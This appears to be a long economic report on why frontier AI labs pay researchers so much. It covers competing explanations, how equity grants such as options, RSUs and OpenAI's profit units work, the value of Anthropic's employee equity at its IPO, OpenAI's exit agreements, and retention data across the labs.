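Including equity, research and development staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing these models, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. Without equity, the staff share was between about 20% and 33%. The hardware cost rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, but the staff share changed little because the number of contributors also rose, from 25 to 284. The 49% was for Gemini Ultra and is probably unusually high, since Google makes its own chips cheaply and listed 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little. Cottier and colleagues warned against applying these shares to later models.

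The 2026 filings suggest that compute costs have since grown faster than pay, even though Anthropic's average package is nearly four times the one that Cottier and colleagues assumed. Anthropic's third-quarter pay bill of $1.7 billion was 15% of its combined spending on pay and compute. This share is not directly comparable with the older estimates, because Anthropic's compute costs include running its models for customers, and its pay bill includes sales staff and lawyers. If research accounted for half of each, the share would still be 15%. If research used half the compute and every employee worked on it, the share would be 26%, still below the lowest of the 2024 estimates. Counting the stock that Anthropic has promised but not yet recorded would raise the pay bill by about half, and the 15% to about 21%.

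A researcher therefore needs to make very little difference to cover her pay. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on compute. Someone paid $20 million a year would cover her pay by making that compute 0.05% more productive. One of Meta's largest reported packages, at $62.5 million a year, would require a 0.16% improvement. These figures use the average cost of compute, and a saving may be worth more because a lab that needs less compute can cut its most expensive compute first. Nolan reports that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" for Anthropic than compute under its multi-year deals.

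Recruiters in China use the same reasoning, according to 宁. If a badly chosen setting causes a training run on tens of thousands of chips to fail, the company can lose tens of millions of yuan in a few days, and sometimes more than 100 million ($14 million). Paying several million yuan to someone who prevents one such failure is cheap by comparison. 宁 argues that the premium depends more on the position than on the person, because companies pay extra for whoever can clear the current bottleneck and shift that money when the bottleneck moves to another part of the work.

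These calculations show that labs can afford high pay, but not why they have to offer it. Electricity is also essential for training, yet Cottier and colleagues put energy at no more than 6% of development costs. Labs can buy more electricity at a market price, but higher pay hardly increases the number of experienced researchers in the short term.

It is also hard to know whether a particular person makes a 0.05% difference. When a paper lists 284 contributors, an outsider can hardly tell which of them mattered. People inside the lab know more, because they can train two small models that differ in only one respect and measure the effect of that change. But this tells them how valuable an idea is, not who deserves the credit for it. One person may have suggested the change, another may have made it run on real hardware, and a third may have noticed that the first test was faulty.

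However, high pay can make sense even when a lab can't tell exactly who deserves credit for what. Gabaix and Landier define talent as expected talent, given a person's track record. A lab that is right on average about the people it hires can justify its total spending on pay even if it is wrong about many of them. But reputation tends to come from visible work, so labs probably overpay some well-known researchers and underpay some of the engineers who keep training runs going.

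### What a new hire knows about a rival's experiments

Most experiments at a lab fail, and labs rarely publish the failures. A researcher who leaves remembers which ideas worked, which looked promising in small models but failed in large ones, and roughly how much effort each took. Suppose her old lab tested 50 ideas at a cost of $2 million each, and five worked. A rival starting from nothing would have to spend $100 million to find those five. With her advice, it could test only those five for $10 million and finish months earlier. She can help without taking any documents, just by saying which approaches are not worth trying. If she does take confidential material, her old employer may sue.

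Such knowledge also raises the pay of people who never leave. A lab owns its chips and code, but it loses what its staff know when they leave. A researcher with valuable knowledge can therefore demand part of its value to stay.

Some offers fit this explanation. Information about a rival soon goes out of date, so a lab that is paying for it should be willing to pay much of the money early. Meta's largest reported offers in 2025 were weighted towards the first year. However, they could show the same pattern if Meta was compensating recruits for the equity they were giving up.

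Several things limit how much a recruit's knowledge of a rival's results is worth. A result may depend on the old lab's data, software or chips, so an idea that failed there could work elsewhere. Five recruits from the same team mostly know about the same experiments, so the fifth adds less than the first. And a new hire can pass on much of what she remembers within weeks, after which her employer has little reason to keep paying for it. This knowledge therefore explains a large payment on joining better than it explains high pay in the fourth year. Her judgement about which experiments to try next is harder to pass on and keeps its value for longer.

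### Keeping a researcher away from a competitor

A lab may also bid for a researcher partly to keep a competitor from hiring her. This motive is strongest when a small lead brings a large reward, and Vipra and Korinek give reasons to expect that in AI. Training a leading model is very expensive, while serving one more customer costs little, so the average cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They add that because the models have so many uses, companies may in the extreme case "compete for the entire economy".

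Suppose two labs want to hire the same researcher. She would add $30 million a year to the profits of whichever lab hires her, and the other lab would lose $50 million in business to that rival. Each lab is then $80 million better off if it hires her than if its rival does, so each will bid up to that amount. Her pay can approach $80 million even though her work adds only $30 million to her employer's profits. 宁 similarly argues that, in the 2025 offers, employers based their bids on how much they would lose if a rival hired the person.

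Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Customers also seem to respond quickly to the relative quality of models. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to Nolan. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to those of OpenAI and others, although he also mentions claims that demand is seasonally low in those months. One percentage point of growth on the second quarter's revenue of $11.6 billion is $116 million a quarter. If one researcher could make that difference, a lab might reasonably pay her a great deal, though not all of that revenue would be profit.

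There is also evidence against a winner-takes-all race. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A company close to a monopoly would have little reason to cut its prices like this. When several labs are competitive, a rival's new hire harms all the others, so no single lab has a reason to pay the full cost of preventing the hire. Fear of a rival therefore probably adds less to pay than the $50 million in the example, except where two labs are well ahead of the rest.

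Bidding wars also tend to make the winner overpay. Suppose a researcher is worth $20 million a year to any of five labs, which estimate her value at $12 million, $16 million, $20 million, $24 million and $28 million. The estimates are right on average, but the lab with the highest estimate hires her for slightly more than $24 million and loses over $4 million a year. Economists call this the winner's curse. It is worse when a lab recruits from a rival, because the researcher's current employer has seen her work and may have good reason not to match the offer.

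Experienced bidders can allow for this by offering less than their own estimate, or by tying part of the pay to results, as Meta reportedly did in its offer to Andrew Tulloch. A lab that spends $39 billion a year on compute may also prefer losing $4 million on a mistaken hire to losing a good researcher to a rival. This is a reasonable defence of a few expensive offers, but a weaker defence of hundreds.

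When one lab overpays, pay can also rise at other labs. Gabaix and Landier show that if a small fraction of firms pay too much, the pay of all chief executives can rise a lot, because other firms have to pay more to keep theirs. OpenAI's pay increases after Meta's recruiting campaign may be an example. So high pay at many labs is weak evidence that each lab has separately judged its researchers to be worth the money.

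### Starting a company instead

A well-known researcher can also start her own company. Suppose investors would value it at $2 billion and leave her with 20%, a stake worth $400 million on paper. If she has a one-in-five chance of eventually selling the stake at that price, and otherwise gets nothing, it is worth $80 million on average. To match that, a lab would have to offer her about $20 million a year for four years. She may accept less, because the lab's offer is much safer and comes with compute.

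This outside option would keep her pay high even if the labs stopped recruiting from one another. She has it only if her skills are useful outside her current employer, as most frontier skills are. Gabaix and Landier mention a similar explanation for the pay of chief executives, whose jobs have come to depend more on general skills and less on knowledge of a particular firm.

Researchers who leave a large lab to found a company can still return to one. Google paid $2.7 billion to license the technology of the chatbot start-up Character.AI and rehired its two founders, according to 宁. In a license-and-hire deal like this one, a large firm gets the use of a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. A researcher who expects such a deal has less to lose by leaving a lab.

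The best evidence that the option of founding a company raises researchers' pay is that founders such as Tulloch have turned down very large offers to stay at their own companies. But few researchers have the reputation to raise hundreds of millions of dollars, so this option helps explain the pay of the most famous researchers much more than the high average pay across Anthropic's workforce.

This option also exists only while investors will fund new labs, and the same abundance of money has made the existing labs rich. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, which would cover its pay bill for about 19 years at the third quarter's rate. The four largest cloud companies plan more than $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to 宁. He argues that how long such buyers can keep paying so much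 depends on their cash. On this view, researchers are expensive mainly because their employers have so much money, and their pay is weak evidence of what they produce.

However, a rich lab has no reason to pay more than it takes to outbid the others. Abundant capital raises pay mainly by increasing what the second-highest bidder can offer. The labs also spend most of the money on compute, which makes good researchers more productive. Pay could therefore closely follow the supply of capital and still reflect what researchers contribute.

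A related objection is that high pay reflects power inside the company. Some economists argue that chief executives take advantage of weak boards to pay themselves too much. Acemoglu's lecture cites a 2001 study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that chief executives without effective boards were rewarded more for gains they had not caused. Gabaix and Landier reply that, taken literally, this explanation implies that the average American chief executive steals about 80% of his pay, which they find implausible. But they accept that the explanation may be important in extreme cases.

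The argument applies less directly to researchers, because they do not set their own pay, but it may apply better to the people who hire them. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, and Zuckerberg has similar control at Meta. Outside shareholders can do little to stop founders with this much control from overpaying because they are determined to win. This could help to explain Meta's few largest offers, which are also extreme cases.

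### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Since 2025 the leading labs have gained more compute, more cash, higher valuations and stronger rivals at about the same time. We would expect each of these changes to raise pay generally. To separate their effects, we would need cases where they happened at different times, or detailed records of what labs paid individual researchers.

| Explanation | What pay records should show if it is important |
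|---|---|
| Scale | Pay rises when the labs' compute grows, even if their cash does not |
| Knowledge of a rival's experiments | Offers are smaller for people who left the rival a year ago, and for later recruits from the same team |
| Keeping people from a competitor | A lab pays more for a close rival's employee than for an equally productive person from elsewhere |
| Founding a company | When investors stop funding new labs, pay falls most for the few people who could have founded one |
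| Overpayment | Expensive recruits produce less than their employers expected, especially when many labs were bidding |
| Abundant capital or weak control | Pay rises with a lab's cash or share price, even if its compute and results do not improve |

Very little of this evidence is public, but the labs have much of what an economist would need: individual pay, previous employers, competing offers and the measured effect of particular changes to a model.

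A sharp fall in AI investment would be the best test of whether scale or the supply of capital better explains researchers' pay. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Its researchers could therefore still have enormous amounts of compute for some time after new money became scarce. Scale would be the better explanation if their pay held up during that time, and the supply of capital would be if their pay fell quickly.

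## Why is most of the pay in equity, and how does it work?

Most of researchers' pay is equity, so it would fall if investment in AI collapsed, even before any lab cut an offer. Paying in equity saves a young company cash and attracts people who expect the company to succeed. It also tends to raise staff pay just when rivals are raising their offers. At Anthropic, equity has made many employees far richer than planned, because the shares multiplied in value after the company promised them.

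### From the offer letter to the sale

A researcher's offer from a private lab might include $4 million of equity over four years. The lab converts this sum into a number of shares, so if it values each share at $40, she gets rights to 100,000 shares. That number then stays fixed while the dollar value of the shares changes. She also needs to know how many shares exist, since 100,000 is 0.01% of a company with a billion shares but 0.1% of one with 100 million.

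If the rights are options, the grant also sets a strike price. American tax rules penalise staff whose strike price is below the share's market value on the grant date, so private companies pay for an independent appraisal and set the strike price at the appraised value. Her strike price would be $40. Investors often pay more than the appraised value because their preferred shares have first claim on the company's money if it does badly. A recruiter who multiplies the number of shares by the investors' price therefore makes the offer look bigger than it is.

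The equity then vests over time, commonly at 1/48 of the grant each month, or about 2,083 shares. Many companies add a waiting period, known as a cliff. With a one-year cliff, nothing vests for 12 months and then 25,000 shares vest at once. If she leaves after 11 months, she gets no shares, and if she leaves after 30 months, she keeps 62,500 and forfeits the other 37,500.

She may owe tax long before she gets any money from the shares. Suppose each share is worth $100 when she exercises 25,000 options. She pays $1 million for shares worth $2.5 million, and US tax law normally treats the $1.5 million difference as wages. At a combined federal and Californian rate of about 50%, she owes $750,000. In total, she has spent $1.75 million on shares that she can't yet sell and that could still fall in value.

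Another type, the incentive stock option, postpones most of this tax until she sells the shares and can lower the rate, although a separate minimum tax may still apply when she exercises. The law limits this tax treatment to options on $100,000 of shares becoming exercisable each year, valued when the options were granted. That covers 2,500 shares a year if they were worth $40 each at the grant, or 200,000 a year for someone who joined when they were worth 50 cents.

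An RSU has no strike price, and the tax applies to the full value of the shares when the company delivers them. The company usually withholds some of the shares to pay the tax.

Finally, she needs a buyer for her shares. A private company can usually block sales, so she has to wait for a tender offer or a stock-market listing. If she resigns first, she keeps the shares she already owns, but many companies give departing employees only 90 days to exercise vested options. If she can't afford the strike price and the tax in that time, she loses the options.

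### Options, RSUs and OpenAI's profit units

An option is worth less than a share because its holder has to pay the strike price to get the share. Suppose the lab values an option at half the price of a share. Then $4 million buys either 100,000 RSUs or 200,000 options with a strike price of $40. The table gives the value of each grant before tax once everything has vested.

| Later share price | 200,000 options | 100,000 RSUs |
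|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | $2 million |
| $40 | $0 | $4 million |
| $100 | $12 million | $10 million |
| $400 | $72 million | $40 million |

Options suit early employees of a small company because the strike price is negligible and the employees gain from nearly all of the later growth. At a company already worth hundreds of billions of dollars, options are expensive to exercise and become worthless if the valuation falls. Companies therefore commonly switch to RSUs as they grow.

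OpenAI's for-profit arm, set up in 2019, belonged to a non-profit and had a cap on its investors' returns, so it gave staff profit participation units (PPUs) instead of ordinary shares. A PPU was a claim on part of the arm's future profits. It vested over time like an RSU and had no strike price to pay. But OpenAI had no profits to distribute, so in practice staff could turn PPUs into money only when the company arranged for someone to buy them. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured the arm as a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and no cap on profits, which made its equity much more like other companies' equity.

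### Dropping the waiting period and replacing lost equity

OpenAI cut the waiting period before new employees' first shares vest from 12 months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to the Wall Street Journal, which also reported a similar change at Elon Musk's xAI. With stock pay averaging about $1.5 million a year, a six-month wait puts about $750,000 at risk if a recruit leaves or is dismissed before it ends. That risk matters to someone whose shares already vest every month in her current job. The Journal reported that OpenAI also wanted new staff to take risks in their work without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested.

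A waiting period before equity vests protects an employer from giving equity to bad hires. Without one, a recruit who leaves after three months keeps three months of equity. A frontier lab can accept this cost more easily than most companies because even in a short stay, an experienced recruit can pass on what she knows about a rival.

The recruiter also has to make up for the unvested equity she would forfeit. He lists each block with its vesting date, values it at the current share price, and offers cash or new shares to replace it. Suppose her employer granted her 100,000 RSUs, valued at $40 each, and half have vested. If the shares are now worth $100, replacing the other 50,000 costs a rival $5 million, although her employer valued them at $2 million when it granted them. A lab whose shares have risen quickly is therefore expensive to recruit from, even if its original grants were modest.

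The researcher and the recruiter may disagree about what her forfeited shares are worth. If she expects them to double, $5 million won't persuade her to leave. But she might accept $4 million of Meta's shares, which she can sell on the stock market, for $5 million of shares she can't sell. If a large block of her old shares vests in six weeks, the recruiter can save money by letting her start after that. Some of Meta's 2025 offers reportedly included stock that vests immediately, which removes the risk of giving up the old equity and then losing the new equity too.

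### Why pay in shares if one employee barely moves the price?

Shares give staff at a large lab only a tiny incentive to work harder for the company's success, although that is the obvious reason to grant them. Anthropic has about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A researcher with 100,000 of them owns 0.00075% of the company. If her work raises the company's value by $20 million, her shares gain about $150.

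The economist Paul Oyer proposed another reason in a 2004 article, *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* Staff can get better outside offers when their industry is booming, and renegotiating everyone's pay each time is costly. If the firm's share price rises in the same booms, equity raises staff pay automatically.

For example, suppose a researcher could earn $2 million a year elsewhere in a normal market, $3 million in a boom and $1.5 million in a slump. A lab that pays her $2 million in cash will have to renegotiate or lose her in the boom, and will overpay her in the slump. Suppose instead that it pays her $1 million in cash and 10,000 shares a year, and that a share is worth $100 in a normal market, $200 in a boom and $50 in a slump. Her pay then matches her outside offers in all three cases without renegotiation.

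This works only if the lab's shares rise when rivals' offers do. If a lab falls behind in a boom, its shares lose value just as competitors bid for its staff. Even a successful lab may need to raise pay. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion to $500 billion in the year to October 2025, but it still raised pay after Meta started recruiting its researchers. The general rise in OpenAI's share price did not match Meta's bids for particular people.

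Oyer and Scott Schaefer compared this explanation with others in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (2005). Using data on the options that American firms gave to middle managers, they calculated whether each theory could explain grants of that size. They rejected the theory that firms used options to make staff work harder, because risk-averse employees want extra pay for accepting an uncertain reward and the firm gets too little extra effort in return. The data were consistent with firms using options to keep staff and to attract people who are optimistic about the firm.

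Paying in equity lets a lab hire people who are optimistic about its prospects for less. Suppose one lab offers $1 million in shares and another offers $1.3 million in cash. A candidate who expects the shares to double takes the shares, while a more doubtful one takes the cash. The first lab saves $300,000 and hires someone who believes in its prospects. This advantage is larger at a private company because outsiders can hardly buy its shares. Now that Anthropic's stock trades publicly, an optimist can accept a cash offer from another lab and use the money to buy Anthropic shares.

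The simplest reason to pay in equity is to save cash, which made most sense when the labs were young and had little revenue. That explains less about Anthropic today, which could easily pay its staff in cash. Paying in equity also reduces the existing owners' portion of the company. If Anthropic's staff received every share they have been promised, those shares would make up about a sixth of all its shares, including the new ones.

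The explanation based on rivals' offers seems to fit the large labs best, because their valuations and researchers' outside offers both depend heavily on how much investors are willing to spend on AI. But Oyer and Schaefer's data are more than 20 years old and come from firms that made far smaller grants, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier labs.

### What Anthropic's staff hold

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites a filing showing that staff held about 1.8 billion options, with an average strike price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share rights. At the offer price, the options would bring an average gain of $80.09 each. If the other rights are valued at the full $83, the total is roughly $235 billion.

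EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gives exact counts from the final prospectus, which lead to a slightly lower figure.

| | Number | Gain per share at $83 | Total gain before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 1,774,342,693 | $80.09 | $142.1 billion |
| RSUs | 1,026,660,010 | $83.00 | $85.2 billion |
| Together | 2,801,002,703 | | $227.3 billion |

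The $232.5 billion in the EconoTimes headline is the total before subtracting the $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise their options. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives a similar total of $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees. Dividing the EconoTimes total by that number of employees gives its average of $43.9 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reports a similar average.

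This average is a poor estimate of what a typical employee owns. None of the RSUs had finished vesting, and some of the options belong to people who have left. The seven co-founders apparently hold options too, judging by the title of Gerut (2026), *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. On the other hand, the total leaves out shares that staff own outright.

Some evidence suggests that those shares are substantial. MarketWatch reports that directors, officers and current and former staff, excluding the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. If that was 10% of their holdings, as the rules on staff sales suggest, they held about 3.15 billion shares and rights to shares, more than all the options and RSUs in the table.

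The totals also change quickly with the share price. At the first day's close of $97.17, the options and RSUs were worth about $267 billion after subtracting the strike price. The shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). That reduced the value of the same holdings to about $224 billion, a paper loss of $43 billion for staff in three trading days.

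Most of this wealth came from growth in the share price after Anthropic granted the equity. A strike price is normally the value of a share when the company grants the option, so the shares under these options were worth about $5.2 billion in total at that time, and the options themselves were worth less. The RSUs were worth roughly $32.3 billion when Anthropic granted them, judging by the expense it had yet to record for them. Anthropic therefore promised its staff equity worth about $37 billion. The other $190 billion, or five-sixths of the total, came from the later growth in the share price, which reflects investors' higher opinion of the company rather than what Anthropic thought it had to pay its researchers.

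The timing of a grant can matter more than the recipient's seniority. Anthropic options outstanding at the end of 2023 had an average strike price of 52 cents, according to The Queenslander's *Anthropic float a windfall for staff with stock options* (2026), a syndicated Reuters report. A junior employee who received options on $200,000 of shares at that price could buy about 385,000 shares and would gain $31.7 million at the offer price of $83. Suppose a senior researcher received $10 million of RSUs at the end of September 2026, when the filing's figures imply a value of about $70 a share. His grant would be 50 times as large as hers but worth only $11.9 million at the offer price, and he wouldn't yet have earned most of it.

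No public document shows how Anthropic's equity is distributed among staff. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would each hold at least $100 million, The Queenslander reported. Fore's figure is at least 400 employees. Hill's figure equals nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's workforce at the end of 2024, which was about 940 people. This is possible, given how low the early strike prices were, but Hill's estimate comes from a model, not a list of shareholders.

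Anthropic also gives staff other than the founders a special class of stock, Class E, which it describes in its original filing. These shares carry votes on a few matters but no economic rights, so they are not part of pay.

### How staff turn shares into money

In a tender offer, the company sets a price, decides who may sell and how much, and gives holders a few weeks to accept. Investors usually buy the shares, but the company may also buy them. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in the five years to June 2026, paying employees more than $9 billion in total. Another sale in August brought the total to over $16 billion. The table lists the main reported sales. Most of the details come from unnamed people, not filings.

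| Company | Date | Amount | Company's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Not disclosed | $58 billion |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | Less than $5–6 billion | $350 billion |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion |

Sources disagree about the date of the $6.6 billion sale. *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, dates it to October 2025, while 李's *IPO前再套现* gives October 2024. The later date is almost certainly right, because the sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and the company was worth only $157 billion in October 2024. It raised $6.6 billion from investors that month, which probably explains the confusion.

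In the August 2026 sale, unlike earlier ones, OpenAI bought the shares itself. When investors such as Thrive Capital or SoftBank buy from staff, the company spends nothing. This time it paid about $7 billion, nearly twice the $3.7 billion of cash it had used up in the first quarter, according to 金融界. A company that buys back its own shares has only postponed the cash cost of paying in equity, and if the shares have risen, it pays more than the original grant was worth.

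Staff do not always want to sell. CNBC reported that OpenAI had authorised up to $10.3 billion of share sales in October 2025, but current and former employees sold only about two-thirds of that. Investors were ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of Anthropic shares in early 2026, but staff sold less, perhaps because some expected a better price after the listing, according to 金融界. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported that by July private trades implied a value of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and almost nobody would sell. The offer price valued the company at about $1.4 trillion, four times its valuation at the early-2026 sale, but the shares of staff who waited rose less than fourfold because Anthropic had issued new shares in between.

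Once a company goes public, staff can sell their shares on the stock market, but usually not all at once. Under a lock-up agreement, existing shareholders promise not to sell for a set time, so that heavy selling doesn't depress the price. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual. According to The Queenslander, the final rules allowed employees other than the founders to sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, and they may sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026.

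According to MarketWatch, up to 303 million shares become free to sell on 15 December and another 303 million on 5 January, followed by 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February. About 1.7 billion more follow on the second full trading day after the annual results. Some of these shares belong to outside investors, and nobody knows how many holders will sell.

The co-founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering itself, for about $280 million each at the fixed price of $83, Novaknown reports. Employees had to sell on the market, where the first trade was at $111.50, so those who sold early on the first day may have received a better price than the founders. But they carried more risk on the shares they kept. An employee with 100,000 shares who sold 10,000 at the first day's close received $972,000, and by 24 November her other 90,000 shares had lost $1.4 million in value.

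### Selling shares makes it easier to stay and easier to leave

Regular share sales make equity more credible as pay. A candidate who has never seen anyone at a lab sell a share will value $1 million of its stock well below $1 million in cash. She will value it more highly if the lab has held eight sales and she knows people who bought houses with the proceeds. Sales also help current employees, who may need the money to pay tax on their stock, as Wilson notes.

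But selling shares also makes leaving affordable. An employee with $10 million of shares she can't sell and modest savings still needs her salary. Once she has sold $4 million of them, she can live on the proceeds for years, start a company or take a university job. She can also afford to exercise her remaining options before the deadline for employees who leave.

A lock-up does little to prevent this, because it only restricts when she can sell her shares. The unvested part of her equity gives her a stronger reason to stay. At the end of September, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, The Queenslander reported. If the same proportion of the options had vested by the listing, about $140 billion of the $227 billion in options and RSUs still depended on the holders continuing to work there. That is about $26 million per employee,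 though the founders may hold some of it and early hires probably hold more than the average.

A rival would have to replace much of that sum to recruit the average employee, so for most staff the money should matter more than the freedom that a first sale gives them. This may not be true for the few hundred people who already have $100 million, since another $26 million would hardly change how they live.

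### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vested equity is supposed to belong to employees whatever they do after leaving. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI that spring because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, and he refused to sign. The New York Times put his equity at about $1.7 million, which he said was most of his family's wealth. A researcher with a larger stake could have lost tens of millions of dollars by choosing to speak freely.

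Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in the documents and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity and to exclude them from tender offers. Tender offers were then practically the only way to sell PPUs, so being excluded could be almost as bad for an owner as having the PPUs cancelled.

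Within days, OpenAI wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless that promise was mutual, and said it would remove the terms from its exit papers. The following month, CNBC reported that OpenAI had also set lower limits on tender sales for former staff than for current staff. In one round, the limits were $2 million for former staff and $10 million for current staff. OpenAI said it would apply the same limits to both groups in future.

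A private company can decide whether and when its former staff may sell their shares. It loses most of that power when it lists on a stock exchange, because former employees can sell to anyone once their lock-up ends.

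## Does high pay keep researchers from leaving?

High pay keeps many researchers from leaving, but it has often failed to keep the most sought-after ones, because rival labs can pay them just as much. Several people whom Meta recruited in 2025 left within about a year, including one on a package reportedly worth more than $200 million. Anthropic seems to have lost a smaller share of its staff than its main rivals, even though it refused to match Meta's offers. However, its shares were rising so fast that staying was very profitable. California law does little to stop researchers from moving between labs, and most of the large American labs have their headquarters there.

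### AI staff moving between companies

The broadest data come from Li, Zheng and colleagues' *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026). They used about 535 million employment records covering 2010 to 2022 from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. They classed a job as AI work if its title or description contained one of a list of keywords, and counted a move whenever a person's next job was at a different parent company. They mapped the moves for each year in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

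AI hiring became more concentrated. The top tenth of recruiting firms made 56% of AI hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022, while the equivalent share for other jobs stayed near 83%. Firms that had already hired many AI staff also found it easier to hire more. By the study's estimate for the United States, a firm with twice as many past AI hires as another would make about 2.06 times as many new ones.

Firms that ranked high for attracting AI workers were less likely to stay there than firms that ranked high for other jobs. Li and colleagues ranked firms with PageRank, which scores a firm highly if it receives many people from other high-scoring firms. Of the American firms in the top tenth for AI moves, 72.6% were still in the top tenth a year later, compared with 90.5% for other jobs. Part of this difference may be noise, since there are far fewer AI moves and a handful of hires can change a firm's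 rank.

The study provides little evidence about frontier researchers. Its data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and its ten most central U.S. firms include Walmart and General Motors. It also relates job moves to firms' market value rather than to pay.

### Arrivals and departures at each lab

Three firms have published counts for individual labs: Zeki Data, a British data company; People in AI, which analyses LinkedIn profiles; and SignalFire, a venture capital firm. None of them has access to the labs' personnel records.

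| Compiler | What it measured | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignalFire (2025) | Share of staff still there after two years | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| SignalFire | Engineers arriving per departure, year to August 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 2 |
| Zeki Data | Researchers and advanced engineers arriving per departure, 2025 | 22 | 5.7 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 |
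| People in AI | Research scientists arriving per departure, year to August 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0.99 |

SignalFire's two-year retention rates are the best known, but they cover people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. They can't show whether the 2025 offers kept researchers from leaving. At a constant annual rate, about 11% of Anthropic's recruits and 20% of Meta's left each year. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its figure covers a small group. Meta's probably covers the whole company, because SignalFire (2026) explains that LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI group separately. The 2026 edition gives no retention rates by lab.

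Zeki's figures are more recent. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki left out managers and executives, and it may have missed people who have no public profile.

The ratio of arrivals to departures is a poor measure of loyalty on its own, because a lab can improve it just by hiring more. Zeki's growth rates allow a rough correction. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022. If it started 2025 with 100 people and grew at that rate, its ratio of 22 to 1 means it hired about 159 and lost seven. OpenAI grew by 97% a year, so if it also started with 100 people, its ratio means it hired about 118 and lost 21. On these numbers, Anthropic kept its people much better than OpenAI, even after accounting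 for its faster growth.

People in AI's figures imply about five arrivals on Anthropic's research staff for each departure, rather than 22. 宁 reports that the research staff grew by about 150% in the year to August 2026 and that nearly three-quarters of them had joined within those 12 months. If 100 researchers became 250 and about 185 of those were new, only 65 of the original 100 remained. The other 35 had left or had changed to jobs that People in AI doesn't count as research. 宁 also reports a median stay of 0.8 years, but this is less informative because a lab that has just hired most of its staff will have a short median stay even if nobody leaves.

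The two firms disagree about Meta as well. People in AI counted 778 research scientists arriving and 785 leaving, about 19% of Meta's research staff in a year, while Zeki found three arrivals per departure. They looked at different jobs, and Zeki's period ended eight months earlier, so both could be right if Meta's departures sped up in 2026. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported SignalFire's count of two engineers arriving at Meta per departure. It also warned that OpenAI and Anthropic were too small and too young to judge fairly on retention.

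These firms gain publicity from striking rankings, and SignalFire uses the same data to help the companies it invests in build their teams. They have no obvious reason to favour one lab, but they do have an incentive to draw firm conclusions from uncertain data. The safest reading is that Anthropic has kept its staff better than OpenAI and Meta have, though by an unknown margin.

### What became of Meta's recruits

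Meta's superintelligence group lost at least eight people in its first two months, according to a Business Insider count cited by Gizmodo. Some of them had worked at Meta for years. The Wall Street Journal reported that August that Meta had recruited more than 50 people for the group, so most of the new recruits had stayed at least that long.

Ethan Knight was one of the first to leave, quitting the group's core team, TBD Lab, within weeks of joining. Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal also left that month. A Meta spokesman said Verma and Agarwal had belonged to the wider superintelligence organisation, not to TBD Lab. The Decoder (2025) dismissed this distinction as hair-splitting.

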